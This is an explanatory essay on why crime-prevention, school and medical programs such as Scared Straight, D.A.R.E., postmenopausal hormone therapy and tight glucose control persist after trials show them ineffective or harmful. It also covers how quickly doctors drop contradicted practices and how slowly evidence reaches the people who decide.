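# Why programs continue after evidence that they fail or do harm

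## What it means for a program to outlast the evidence against it

Governments, schools and hospitals run programs to prevent crime, discourage drug use or treat disease. Some of these programs continue for years, even decades, after good tests have shown that they do nothing or make matters worse. Criminologists, education researchers and physicians have each described this in their own field.

On August 18, 2003, Illinois Governor Rod Blagojevich signed a law ordering the Chicago Board of Education to identify pupils at risk of committing crimes and take them on a guided tour of a prison. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 93-0538* limits the tours to pupils guilty of serious misconduct, requires a parent's written approval, and states that the tour is meant to discourage criminal behavior. Fifteen months earlier, the criminologist Anthony Petrosino and colleagues had published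 a systematic review (an organized search for every sound study of a question) of programs that take young people to prisons. They concluded that the visits increase offending.

The politicians had reasons for the law. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Buehler (2004), in *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reissued the review with a brief on the new law and describe desperate parents, and children joining gangs at 11 or 12. The governor wanted to "give some kids a chance to see what happens" if they broke the rules. The research was also public. The Chicago Tribune reported one opponent's objection that the tours would resurrect Scared Straight, an older program that studies had found ineffective. FindLaw's *Prison tour pilot program* (2025) still lists the mandate as current law, though that does not prove that any tours have taken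 place.

### What counts as negative evidence

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive a program or go without it, so later differences between the groups come from the program or from luck, not from who chose to sign up. A meta-analysis pools several trials into one estimate and gives the more precise trials more weight. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in the two groups. If the outcome is reoffending, a ratio of 1 means no difference and a higher ratio means the program's participants did worse. Researchers report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that are plausible given the data.

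Negative evidence is a finding, from a credible comparison, that a program is ineffective (it has no useful effect) or backfires (it has a harmful one). A study that fails to detect an effect does not qualify. In Illinois in the late 1970s, a regional planning commission randomly assigned 161 youths to visit the Menard prison or to do nothing. Later, 17% of the visitors had contact with the police, against 12% of the others. That gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.8, so the visits might have cut the odds of police contact by more than a third or nearly quadrupled them. These numbers alone could not establish what effect the tours had, though the evaluators prudently advised against continuing them.

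To show that a program has no useful effect, researchers need an estimate precise enough to rule out any benefit that would justify its cost. One prison-visit program in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant, so even a tiny drop in crime would have repaid it. A course that takes up 17 weeks of police and classroom time needs a larger benefit to be worthwhile. To show harm, the whole confidence interval has to fall on the harmful side of "no difference".

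### Scared Straight

The original Scared Straight began in the 1970s at a New Jersey prison, where inmates serving life sentences confronted visiting teenagers with graphic and often exaggerated accounts of rape and murder behind bars. Film and television made it famous, and more than 30 jurisdictions copied it. Some of the many related programs are gentler, with a tour, a talk about bad choices, or a day spent living as a prisoner. All of them are based on the idea that seeing prison up close will deter young people from crime.

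Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) updated the review under the same title for both the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, and its social-policy counterpart, the Campbell Collaboration. They found nine randomized trials, run in eight US states and dated between 1967 and 1992. The 946 participants were nearly all male and mostly in their mid-teens. Seven of the trials reported what share of each group went on to offend, and pooling their results gives an odds ratio of 1.68 (interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 of every 100 youths would reoffend without visiting a prison, that ratio means about 42 of every 100 would reoffend after a visit, with an interval from 34 to 50.

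| Program | Youths compared | Odds ratio for offending | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan reformatory tours, 1967 | 60 | 3.75 | 1.11–12.67 |
| Illinois, Menard prison, 1979 | 161 | 1.51 | 0.61–3.77 |
| Michigan JOLT, 1979 | 227 | 1.05 | 0.54–2.07 |
| Virginia Insiders, 1981 | 80 | 1.09 | 0.44–2.66 |
| Texas Face-to-Face, 1981 | 79 | 1.48 | 0.57–3.83 |
| New Jersey Scared Straight, 1982 | 81 | 5.45 | 1.65–18.02 |
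| California SQUIRES, 1983 | 108 | 2.09 | 0.86–5.09 |

Only two of the seven intervals exclude 1, so five of these trials, read singly, settle nothing. But every estimate lies above 1, and together they are hard to put down to luck. (The Campbell version's own plot prints the pooled figure as 1.64, a difference too small to matter.)

The trials have weaknesses. In New Jersey, where the apparent harm was greatest, several of the agencies that referred youths broke the random assignment. The researchers who tested JOLT, a Michigan program built around a tour and a confrontation with inmates, dropped the no-shows from their analysis. Without the New Jersey trial, the pooled ratio falls to 1.47, with an interval that starts at 1.03, barely above 1. Without both trials, the ratio returns to 1.68, with an interval that starts at 1.10. The evidence for harm is good, though it could be stronger.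 There is hardly any evidence for a benefit, and the two trials outside the pool found none either.

Nobody knows why the visits backfire, because the trials measured offending and very little of what might lead to it. Petrosino and colleagues had suspected that the brutality of the inmates' performances was to blame, but they dropped this explanation when they noticed that the 1967 Michigan program, apparently just a tour of a reformatory, had one of the worst results. The Michigan result is directly relevant to Chicago, where the law prescribes a guided tour.

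### D.A.R.E.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., sends police officers into classrooms. The Los Angeles police and school district created it in 1983. In the original curriculum, an officer taught 17 weekly lessons, mainly to fifth and sixth graders, on the effects of drugs, ways to refuse them, self-esteem and stress. Schools could use that curriculum until 2009. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's online register of program ratings, lists it as ineffective.

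*A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) pooled eight rigorous evaluations. It reported effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups as a fraction of the ordinary spread among pupils; by convention, 0.2 is small. The average effect on drug use was 0.06, and no single study found an effect above 0.11. Programs with more interactive teaching did substantially better.

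A defender could reply that these studies stopped too soon. Few 11-year-olds use drugs, so a course that protected them at 16 would look useless at 12. Rosenbaum and Hanson (1998), in *Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education*, answered that objection by following 1,798 Illinois pupils for more than six years, to the end of high school. They matched 36 elementary schools in 18 pairs and randomly chose which school in each of the 12 urban and suburban pairs would get D.A.R.E. They couldn't do this in the six rural pairs because of officers' availability. Past-month marijuana use rose from 2.5% of the pupils to more than 25% over the later surveys, so there was considerable use to prevent.

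Rosenbaum and Hanson found no significant difference between pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. and those who had not on any of their four main measures of drug and alcohol use. Right after the lessons, the D.A.R.E. pupils had shown more self-esteem, more assertiveness and a better opinion of the police, but these gains disappeared within a year.

In the suburbs, D.A.R.E. pupils reported more drug use than their counterparts, by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Rosenbaum and Hanson took this seriously, partly because a separate study with different pupils had found the same pattern. But the evidence of harm is weak. When the researchers allowed for the drug lessons that pupils received in later years, three of the four suburban differences became only marginally significant, and if a sample is split by type of community, one type will sometimes stand out by chance. The fair conclusion is that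 the original curriculum had no useful effect and may have done harm in the suburbs. *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (2023), an evaluation of a later version, reports a similar consensus of neutral or small positive effects.

### Medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when a better trial shows that an established practice is no better than, or worse than, what it replaced or doing nothing. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, reviewed 15 years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice, of which 1,373 tested something new and 1,644 tested an established practice. After excluding 19 candidates that systematic reviews contradicted, they counted 396 reversals, or 13% of all the trials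 and 24% of those that tested an established practice.

Sometimes the evidence against a practice is clear. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and adverse events were more common among the wearers (5% against 1%). After cardiac arrest, 3.1% of patients who received chest compressions from a machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those who received them by hand.

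Other reversals would fail the stricter test for negative evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count nicotine patches for pregnant smokers as a reversal because of a trial in which 9.4% of women with a real patch quit, against 7.6% with a placebo. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.96, so the trial does not rule out a sizable benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109; the remaining 78 had no review. The 24% also does not mean that a quarter of medicine fails, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and the editors of these three prestigious journals choose which studies to print.

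### When continued use counts as persistence

Persistence means that a program stays in use after good enough evidence against it has appeared, and that the people responsible could have known about that evidence.

California's SQUIRES program, which has taken juvenile offenders into prison since 1964, shows why the date of the evidence matters. In the 1983 trial, 81% of participants were rearrested within a year, compared with 67% of the controls. Officials responded by ending the evaluation and keeping the program, which was still running when Petrosino and colleagues wrote in 2013. The 1983 result alone was too imprecise to justify condemning SQUIRES, but that defense no longer held once the pooled estimate appeared in 2002.

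D.A.R.E. meets the conditions too. Ennett and colleagues published their evidence against it in a leading public-health journal in 1994, and Rosenbaum and Hanson reported that it was in about 70% of US school districts in 1996. By 2007, D.A.R.E. America, the organization behind the program, reported more than 75%, and *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review of the Effectiveness of the D.A.R.E. Program* (2009) repeats that figure. Changes to the curriculum complicate the comparison between the two figures. A medical reversal by itself meets only the first condition. It becomes persistence if doctors continue the practice afterwards, and how fast they stop is a separate question.

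It makes more sense to count Chicago than to leave it out, even though Illinois was starting a program there. The evidence concerned prison visits themselves, and a new mandate for them extends their use just as a renewed budget would.

The second condition, that the people running a program could have known about the evidence, matters most when the evidence is unpublished. In the Michigan Department of Corrections' 1967 trial, 43% of the boys who toured the reformatory reoffended, compared with 17% of those who did not. The department gave the result little emphasis in a short internal report, which it never published. The New Jersey inmates who started Scared Straight eight years later had no way to know about the trial, so they were not persisting despite the evidence. Michigan's own officials could have known, yet by 1979 young offenders in four Michigan counties were visiting prison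 again under JOLT. It is arguable whether one trial of 60 boys was strong enough evidence to stop the visits, but it was certainly strong enough to justify another trial before they resumed. "Could have known" is also a better test than "knew", because otherwise officials could avoid responsibility by not reading the evidence.

A program is harder to judge when people keep it for a purpose the trials never measured. Some prison staff defend the visits because they help the inmates who give the talks, and some research supports this. The trials counted offenses by teenagers, so they cannot refute a claim about inmates. If the visits were merely useless to the teenagers, a prison that ran them openly for the inmates' sake would be running a different, still untested program rather than persisting in a failed one. This reasoning does not cover evidence of harm, since the extra crimes have victims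 whatever the visits are for. Petrosino and colleagues also point out that inmates can instead tutor one another or make toys for children in hospital. Illinois cannot use this defense in any case, because its law gives the aim as crime prevention, which the trials did measure.

Persistence has several competing explanations. The findings may take years to reach the officials, teachers or doctors who make the decision. The program may seem so obviously right, with a believable mechanism and grateful participants, that statistical evidence against it changes few minds. People who gain money, work, standing or goodwill from the program may defend it. Those who chose it may put in still more because it was their choice and they have already spent so much. Managers may respond to bad results by revising or renaming the program, so that the old studies no longer seem to apply. Continuing is sometimes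 sensible, because the evidence is weaker than the critics think or because nothing better is available to replace the program.

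## How quickly doctors drop practices that trials have contradicted

Medicine has the best records of whether practices continue after evidence against them, because pharmacies, insurers and hospitals log prescriptions and operations in order to get paid. Researchers can use these records to see what doctors did after a trial contradicted a practice. They call a decline or end of use after such evidence de-adoption. Doctors have abandoned some practices within a year and continued others unchanged. These large differences in speed are much better established than the reasons for them.

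### Measuring the decline

The simplest method is to compare use before a trial's publication with use afterward, but this misleads if use was already rising or falling. Many researchers therefore use an interrupted time series. They take monthly or quarterly measurements, fit a line to the ones before publication, and check whether the later ones depart from that line. A common version is:

use in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *after* + *d* × (months since publication)

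Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before publication. The term *after* is 0 before publication and 1 from then on, so *c* is any sudden change in level and *d* is any change in slope. If *c* and *d* are both zero, use continued on its earlier trend.

The old trend mattered a lot for erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), which doctors give to kidney patients with anemia to prompt the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Results published in October 2009 from TREAT, a large placebo-controlled trial, showed that using one of these drugs, darbepoetin, to reach a high hemoglobin target did not reduce deaths, heart problems or kidney problems, and raised the risk of stroke.

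*Uptake of evidence by physicians* (Vu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tracked ESA use in US insurance claims. Among commercially insured kidney patients, the share on darbepoetin fell from 12% in January 2007 to 8% in September 2009, the month before TREAT came out. The share on epoetin, an older ESA, fell from 16% to 10%. The decline may have begun because trials in 1998 and 2006 had raised safety concerns, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed it to TREAT.

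In the regression results, darbepoetin use in this group fell more slowly after TREAT than before it (0.03 percentage points a month instead of 0.13), even though darbepoetin was the drug tested in the trial. Epoetin use fell faster after the trial than before it (0.25 points a month instead of 0.07). Darbepoetin use dropped suddenly, by 0.6 to 1.3 points depending on the type of insurance, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its safety warning for both drugs in June 2011.

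Even with a good time series, researchers often can't tell why use changed, because a trial, news coverage, a regulator's warning and a new payment rule can all come within months of one another. A comparison group rules out some of these alternatives. *The relationship between publication of high-quality evidence and changes in the volume* includes one in its analysis of subacromial decompression, an operation for shoulder pain that trials contradicted in 2018. In hospitals across several countries, the trend in these operations fell by 1.6% a month after the trials, with large differences between hospitals. If use had been steady beforehand, it would halve in about three and a half years at that rate. Patients having other muscle and joint procedures showed no such change. But the trials were also followed by a similar monthly rise in other procedures, so some patients may have had a different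 procedure instead.

### The overall record

The broadest collection of such studies is *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without pooling it into one estimate. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015) searched the literature up to March 2014 and found 39 studies that tracked the use of a practice after evidence against it appeared. Use fell in 36 of them. It fell in 25 of the 27 studies of harmful practices and in 9 of the 11 studies of ineffective ones.

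The count is limited evidence that doctors respond well, because it includes any drop in use, large or small. The 39 studies also cover far fewer than 39 practices, since eight concern anti-inflammatory painkillers and seven concern hormone therapy, both famous cases. In nine studies, the manufacturer had taken a drug off the market, so doctors had no choice about that drug. Researchers may also be more inclined to study a practice when they can see that its use has changed.

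How quickly doctors seem to drop a practice also depends on what is counted. After trials contradicted vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a broken vertebra, referrals fell but a larger share of the referred patients had the procedure.

### Fast cases and slow ones

Hormone therapy after menopause is the best-known example of a practice that doctors dropped quickly. American doctors prescribed it widely in the 1990s, partly because observational studies suggested that it protected the heart. In July 2002 the researchers running the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, reported that the combination of estrogen and progestin did more harm than good.

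According to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004), US pharmacies filled about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year, for some 15 million women, before the trial results on combined hormones in July 2002. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, were 66% lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for Premarin fell by 33%, even though it contains estrogen alone, which those results did not cover.

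The decline in menopausal hormone use lasted. Yang and Toriola (2024), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women*, used a national health survey in which interviewers usually saw the medicine containers. The share of postmenopausal women taking hormones fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 16.2% in 2003–2004, 6.7% in 2009–2010 and 4.7% in the last round before the pandemic. Use nearly halved in about two years, then took roughly five more to halve again. In Sweden, use among women aged 50 to 54 fell by more than 80% between 2000 and 2010, according to Sundell, Brynhildsen and colleagues in *Trends in the incidence and prevalence of menopausal hormone therapy in Sweden*. Swedish use began to rise again in 2018, amid a wider rethinking of the risks.

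Activated protein C disappeared from use even faster. Eli Lilly sold it as Xigris for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the PROWESS-SHOCK trial, 26.4% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 24.2% on placebo, according to HSA's *Withdrawal of Xigris® [drotrecogin alfa (activated)] from the market* (2011), a notice from Singapore's medicines regulator. Eli Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide on October 25, 2011. In *Lilly Announces Withdrawal of Xigris® Following Recent Clinical Trial Results* (2011), the company gave the lack of a survival benefit as its reason and said there were no new safety findings. The FDA's *Voluntary market withdrawal of Xigris* (2011) told doctors not to start anyone on it.

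Jones, Bond and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice*, followed 1,150 admissions for septic shock at a London hospital trust and found that use of the drug stopped with the trial and the drug's withdrawal from sale. This is a poor test of how doctors respond to evidence, because they could no longer buy the drug. The trial also could not exclude a modest benefit, since the confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 0.92 to 1.28.

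The evidence against tight glucose control looked stronger at the time, but American doctors hardly reacted. Intensive-care patients often develop high blood sugar, and in 2001 a trial known as Leuven I suggested that using insulin to keep it within a narrow, normal range saved lives. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) gives the results for 6,104 patients in NICE-SUGAR, a much larger international trial. Within 90 days, 27.5% of those under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a looser target. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

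*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 353,464 patients in 113 US intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before Leuven I, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range on their first day. After Leuven I, that share grew by a relative 1.7% per quarter, and it did not change in response to NICE-SUGAR. The only response to NICE-SUGAR was a one-time 22% drop in the proportion of patients with low blood sugar, which suggests that some doctors became more careful without giving up the target.

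This study is seriously limited because it uses blood sugar as a stand-in for insulin treatment and has no comparison series, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature* points out. About a sixth of patients were already in the tight range before Leuven I gave doctors a reason to aim for it, so later readings in that range do not prove that doctors were aiming for it.

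The pattern also differed by place. Average blood sugar among the septic shock patients in London rose gradually out of the tight range, from 5.7 to 7.6 mmol/L (about 103 to 137 mg/dL). According to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, units in those two countries had never adopted tight control, so their practice changed little after NICE-SUGAR. On a graph of use over time, that could look the same as doctors ignoring the trial.

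Tight control probably does not kill patients at the rate NICE-SUGAR suggested. *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual records from several trials, with roughly 14,000 patients in the comparison of deaths. It found that 27.3% died under tight control and 26.8% under conventional control, a difference well within chance. But tight control more than tripled the risk of severe low blood sugar, and the analysis found no benefit in any subgroup. Doctors in 2010 couldn't have known that later evidence would lower the estimate of deaths.

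Stents for stable angina are an intermediate case, in which use fell but did not stop. A stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open, and stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. In 2007 the COURAGE researchers reported that adding a stent to good drug treatment prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than the drugs alone. The scoping review lists three studies in which procedures fell afterward. In one, the fall lasted for up to two years; in another, a considerable number of patients with stable angina still had the procedure. The review records the direction of these changes but not their size. Doctors may also use a stent to relieve pain rather than to prolong life, and a count of procedures doesn't separate the two aims. After the OAT trial contradicted a related practice, opening a blocked artery well after a heart attack, the procedure remained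 as common as before, even once the guidelines had changed.

Doctors may have been even slower to drop the bispectral index monitor, which converts brain activity into a number meant to warn that a patient is awake during surgery. Bolder (2019) reports in *Identifying Medical Reversals* that about half of US operating rooms had one by July 2007. Trials in 2008 and 2011, with about 8,000 patients in total, found no advantage over monitoring the concentration of anesthetic gas. Yet one large Boston hospital used the monitor in about 53% of surgeries in 2013 and 2014. Without earlier figures from the same hospital, nobody can tell whether use there had declined.

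### What might explain the difference

The most direct comparison suggests that doctors drop harmful treatments faster than ineffective ones. Smith, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and provider-level factors associated with changes in utilization of treatments*, tracked the use of two drugs among older Americans on Medicare. One trial had shown that fenofibrate was ineffective when added to a statin in people with diabetes, and another that dronedarone was unsafe for people with a permanent irregular heartbeat. Fenofibrate use started at 6.9% of patients and fell by 0.01 percentage points a quarter, while dronedarone use started at 3.8% and fell by 0.13 points a quarter. At those rates, dronedarone use would take nearly four years to halve, and fenofibrate use more than 80.

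But this compares only two drugs, which differ in their patients and prescribers as well as in what the trials found. The scoping review adds little, because its success rates of 25 in 27 for harmful practices and 9 in 11 for ineffective ones would be nearly equal if one more study of an ineffective practice had recorded a decline. The opposite happened with activated protein C, which disappeared despite having no proven harm, and tight glucose control, which continued even though it appeared to kill people.

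In 1998, the HERS trial did not find that combined hormone therapy protected women with heart disease. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports that among white women in Marin County, California, use of the combination fell by 14% between HERS and a later trial, the Women's Health Initiative, and by 57% in the four or five years after the later trial. Publicity is a popular explanation for the larger drop, and the second trial did get far more attention, but it also involved healthier women and found harm, not just a lack of benefit.

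According to *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004), companies were spending $71 million a quarter on promoting hormones just before the trial. Nine months after it, they had cut that by 37% and stopped advertising to consumers, while prescriptions had fallen by 32%. The companies may have cut spending because demand had fallen, or the cuts may have reduced demand further. Later they promoted a lower-dose version of Prempro, and its prescriptions rose modestly.

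These cases also differ in whether patients can stop the treatment themselves, which the studies do not test. A woman who reads about a trial in the newspaper can stop taking her pills without asking anyone, but a sedated patient in intensive care can't change the unit's glucose target. One of the hormone studies in the scoping review could not determine whether patients or doctors had started the decline, so patients may have driven some of medicine's most impressive de-adoption.

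Only withdrawal from sale has an obvious effect on how quickly doctors drop a drug. Doctors kept prescribing the diet drug fenfluramine after reports of harm and stopped only when it left the market. Warnings alone have had mixed results. The FDA's strongest type of warning made no difference to prescriptions for cisapride, a stomach drug. But when the agency restricted two immunotherapies for bladder cancer in 2018, their use fell by nearly half, according to The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists quickly react to label changes for immunotherapies* (2019).

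Cancer doctors, too, have sometimes dropped a drug before the regulator acted. The FDA can approve a drug on early evidence, on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* covers drugs that failed that trial and later lost their approval for a particular cancer. Its percentages are shares of all new courses of treatment for that cancer.

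| Cancer | From approval to the negative trial | From the negative trial to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative breast | 24.1% | 8.6% |
| Bladder | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Liver | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| Stomach | 71.4% | 38.6% |
| Small-cell lung | 21.0% | 2.5% |
| All five | 35.5% | 15.7% |

Use of these cancer drugs more than halved overall while their approvals still stood. The drugs had shown a lack of benefit rather than new harm, which suggests that doctors don't respond only to danger. Still, more than a third of new stomach cancer treatments in the second period used a drug that had failed its confirmatory trial. The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* describes research by Catherine Hwang and colleagues, who found a similar drop in the use of three drugs that stayed on the market for other uses. They suggest that oncologists may have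 absorbed the results quickly, or that insurers may have stopped paying.

A ready substitute should make a practice easier to drop, but the evidence is mixed. Bladder cancer patients could have chemotherapy instead of immunotherapy, and when rofecoxib left the market, prescriptions for older painkillers rose. Bolder points out that the alternative to a discredited treatment is often an older one, or nothing, which changes both the finances and the psychology of giving it up. Hormone prescriptions, however, fell sharply with only small increases in other forms of the therapy. Intensive care units had an easy substitute, a less demanding glucose target, but those in the United States apparently didn't adopt it.

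The evidence on payment is the thinnest. Medicare and other payers changed their rules for ESAs during the same years as the trials and warnings, so the effects are hard to separate. Companies also have reason to keep promoting a drug while they can still sell it. *Industry promotion of oncology drugs with accelerated approval that failed confirmatory trials* (2025) reports that companies' payments to doctors mostly fell after the bad results but continued for some drugs until withdrawal. Payments for belantamab mafodotin averaged $152,417 a month before the results and $119,066 a month between the results and withdrawal. None of these studies isolated the effect of money, which would require varying what doctors earn while keeping the evidence the same.

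Jones and colleagues propose more broadly that practice changes quickly when a treatment's expense or harm is easy to see. Activated protein C, a proprietary drug, fits this pattern. But doctors at their hospital also cut back on steroids, which are cheap, after a negative trial. Three treatments at one hospital are too few to show whether the rule holds.

Randomized trials give firmer evidence, but only on whether deliberate efforts to reduce a practice work. In *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*, 75 of 109 comparisons with usual care showed a significant reduction. Where effect sizes were available, the middle half of the results ranged from 7% to 42%, with a median of 17%, so the typical effort left most of the low-value care in place.

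### What a slow decline costs

An illustration puts a scale on these differences. Suppose that 100,000 patients a year receive a practice that adds 2.6 deaths per 100 patients, and that use begins to fall on the day the trial appears. The number of patients and the rates of decline are invented. If use halves every *T* years, the number of people treated from then on is:

100,000 × *T* ÷ ln 2, or about 144,000 × *T*

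If use of the practice halves every three years, doctors treat about another 433,000 patients with it, and about 11,250 of them die because of it. If use halves every six months, those figures fall to about 72,000 and 1,900. Both speeds are realistic. Use of the shoulder operation fell at close to the slower speed, and use of Prempro at first fell at about the faster one, dropping by two-thirds within a year of its trial.

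The figure of 2.6 deaths per 100 is the difference between the two groups in NICE-SUGAR (27.5% minus 24.9%), and it is uncertain. The trial's confidence interval corresponds to anything from about 0.4 to 4.9 extra deaths per 100, which would put the number of deaths from the slow decline between roughly 1,700 and 21,000. The difference of 0.5 points in the analysis by Adigbli and colleagues would reduce it to about 2,200, and their interval includes the possibility of no extra deaths. The calculation is therefore not an estimate of how many people tight glucose control killed. But for any harmful practice, a decline that takes six times as long causes six times as many deaths.

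Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals, in which a trial contradicts a practice already in use, among 1,542 randomized trials in three leading cancer journals. Doctors had been using these practices for a median of nine years before the contradicting trial, with a range of one to 50. These are minimum figures because the researchers dated each practice from published proof of its use. They do not include the time doctors kept using a practice after the trial.

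The nine years of use before the trial don't count as persistence, because the decisive evidence did not yet exist. But more patients can receive the practice in those years than during the persistence that follows. At the hypothetical rate of 100,000 patients a year, doctors would treat 900,000 people before the trial, more than twice as many as during the slow decline after it.

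## When the evidence does not reach the people who decide

The trials of hormones and tight glucose control appeared in leading medical journals, where doctors could read them at once. Results about other programs often spread much more slowly, and the simplest explanation for why a failing or harmful program continues is that the people in charge haven't heard the evidence. Dissemination lag is the time between a finding and when decision-makers learn of it.

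Before evidence reaches the officials, teachers or doctors who run a program, researchers have to finish a study, publish it and combine it with other studies, and somebody has to report the result. The people running the program must then believe the result and act on it. A delay at any step looks the same from outside, because the program continues, but the remedies differ.

| Step | What can go wrong | Remedy |
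|---|---|---|
| Study | Nobody tests the program | Money for evaluation |
| Publication | The report stays in a drawer | A public register of trials and a duty to publish |
| Combination | Each study alone is too small to settle anything | Systematic reviews, kept up to date |
| Reporting | Only other researchers read the review | Briefings for those who run or fund the program |
| Belief | Officials misread or discount the result | Clearer presentation of effects and study quality |
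| Action | Officials accept the result but nobody changes the routine | A person with the authority and budget to change it |

### Prison visits from 1967 to 2000

The Michigan Department of Corrections never published its 1967 trial, in which boys who toured a reformatory reoffended more than twice as often as those who did not. According to Petrosino and colleagues, five of the nine trials of prison visits never appeared in a journal or book, and survived only as government documents or dissertations. Petrosino found most of the nine during a wider search for crime-prevention experiments, in which he went through 29 journals by hand and wrote to more than 200 researchers and 100 research centers, a search no prison warden would have done. Sometimes people resist publication because they object to the result, as in the later dispute over publishing the federal D.A.R.E. study.

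Nobody drew the prison-visit trials together until 2000, when Petrosino and colleagues published a preliminary review, followed by the full one in 2002. Yet all seven trials in their pooled estimate date from 1983 or earlier. Anyone with the reports could have done the sum then, by averaging the logarithms of the odds ratios and weighting each trial by its precision:

pooled ln(OR) = Σ *w* × ln(OR) ÷ Σ *w*, where *w* = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

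Combining the trials in date order gives an odds ratio of 1.37 (interval 0.93 to 2.04) after the 1981 trials. Adding the 1982 New Jersey trial raises it to 1.57 (1.08 to 2.28), so the interval now excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Once the 1983 California trial is added, the interval excludes 1 even if the New Jersey trial is left out because of its broken random assignment. Fair evidence of harm therefore existed about 17 years before anyone assembled it.

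Officials had other ways to learn that the visits were doubtful. The New Jersey result came out as a book in 1982. In 1997 a well-publicized University of Maryland review of more than 500 crime-prevention evaluations listed Scared Straight among the programs that don't work, and in 2001 the US Surgeon General's report on youth violence reached the same conclusion. The delay before evidence reaches officials can explain much of the program's spread around 1980, but very little of what happened in Illinois in 2003.

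### Infant sleeping position

From the mid-1950s to 1988, many baby-care books told parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in its 1956 edition. Spock later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit.

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with the research available at the time. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. None of the 40 studies was a randomized trial. Almost all were case-control studies, which compare the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of similar living babies.

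A cumulative meta-analysis recalculates the pooled estimate each time a new study appears. When this method was applied to sleeping position and SIDS, the two studies available by 1970 showed that the odds of SIDS were about three times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs (odds ratio 2.93, interval 1.15 to 7.47). The first overview of the research came out in 1988, and the British government's "Back to Sleep" campaign began in November 1991.

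No study of babies' sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams were collecting data. The lead researcher of the 1970 study doubted his own result because it held for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which parents found them. Later researchers tended to treat front sleeping as one risk factor among many and did not combine the earlier findings.

Gilbert and colleagues estimate the death toll at about 11,000 in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 babies a week. They assumed that the SIDS rate would otherwise have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, its level in the year after the campaign. They estimate at least 50,000 more deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

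These are crude estimates, and two observational studies with a lower bound of 1.15 might not have persuaded a health ministry in 1970. When the researchers compared the front position with all others combined, the difference became statistically significant only in 1986. A review in 1970 would more plausibly have led to another study than to a national campaign, but a study in the early 1970s could still have changed the advice a decade or more sooner.

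The popularity of front sleeping also hid some of its harm. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies already at lower risk, so while doctors recommended the front position, the babies sleeping that way were otherwise safer than average. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect. It could affect studies of any program that careful people take up voluntarily, which is one reason to want randomized trials.

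After campaigns told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, SIDS rates fell by 50–70% in many countries. This is one of the strongest cases for thinking that a harmful practice continued because people lacked information, since they changed what they did soon after hearing the advice.

### Contradicted claims that stay in print

Someone who does look up the research may still find the old answer. Two observational studies from 1993 linked vitamin E supplements to a drop of about 40% in the risk of heart disease, but in January 2000 a large randomized trial called HOPE found no benefit (relative risk 1.05, interval 0.95 to 1.16). *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) classified articles that cited the 1993 studies by whether they supported vitamin E. The supportive share was 77% in 1997, 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005.

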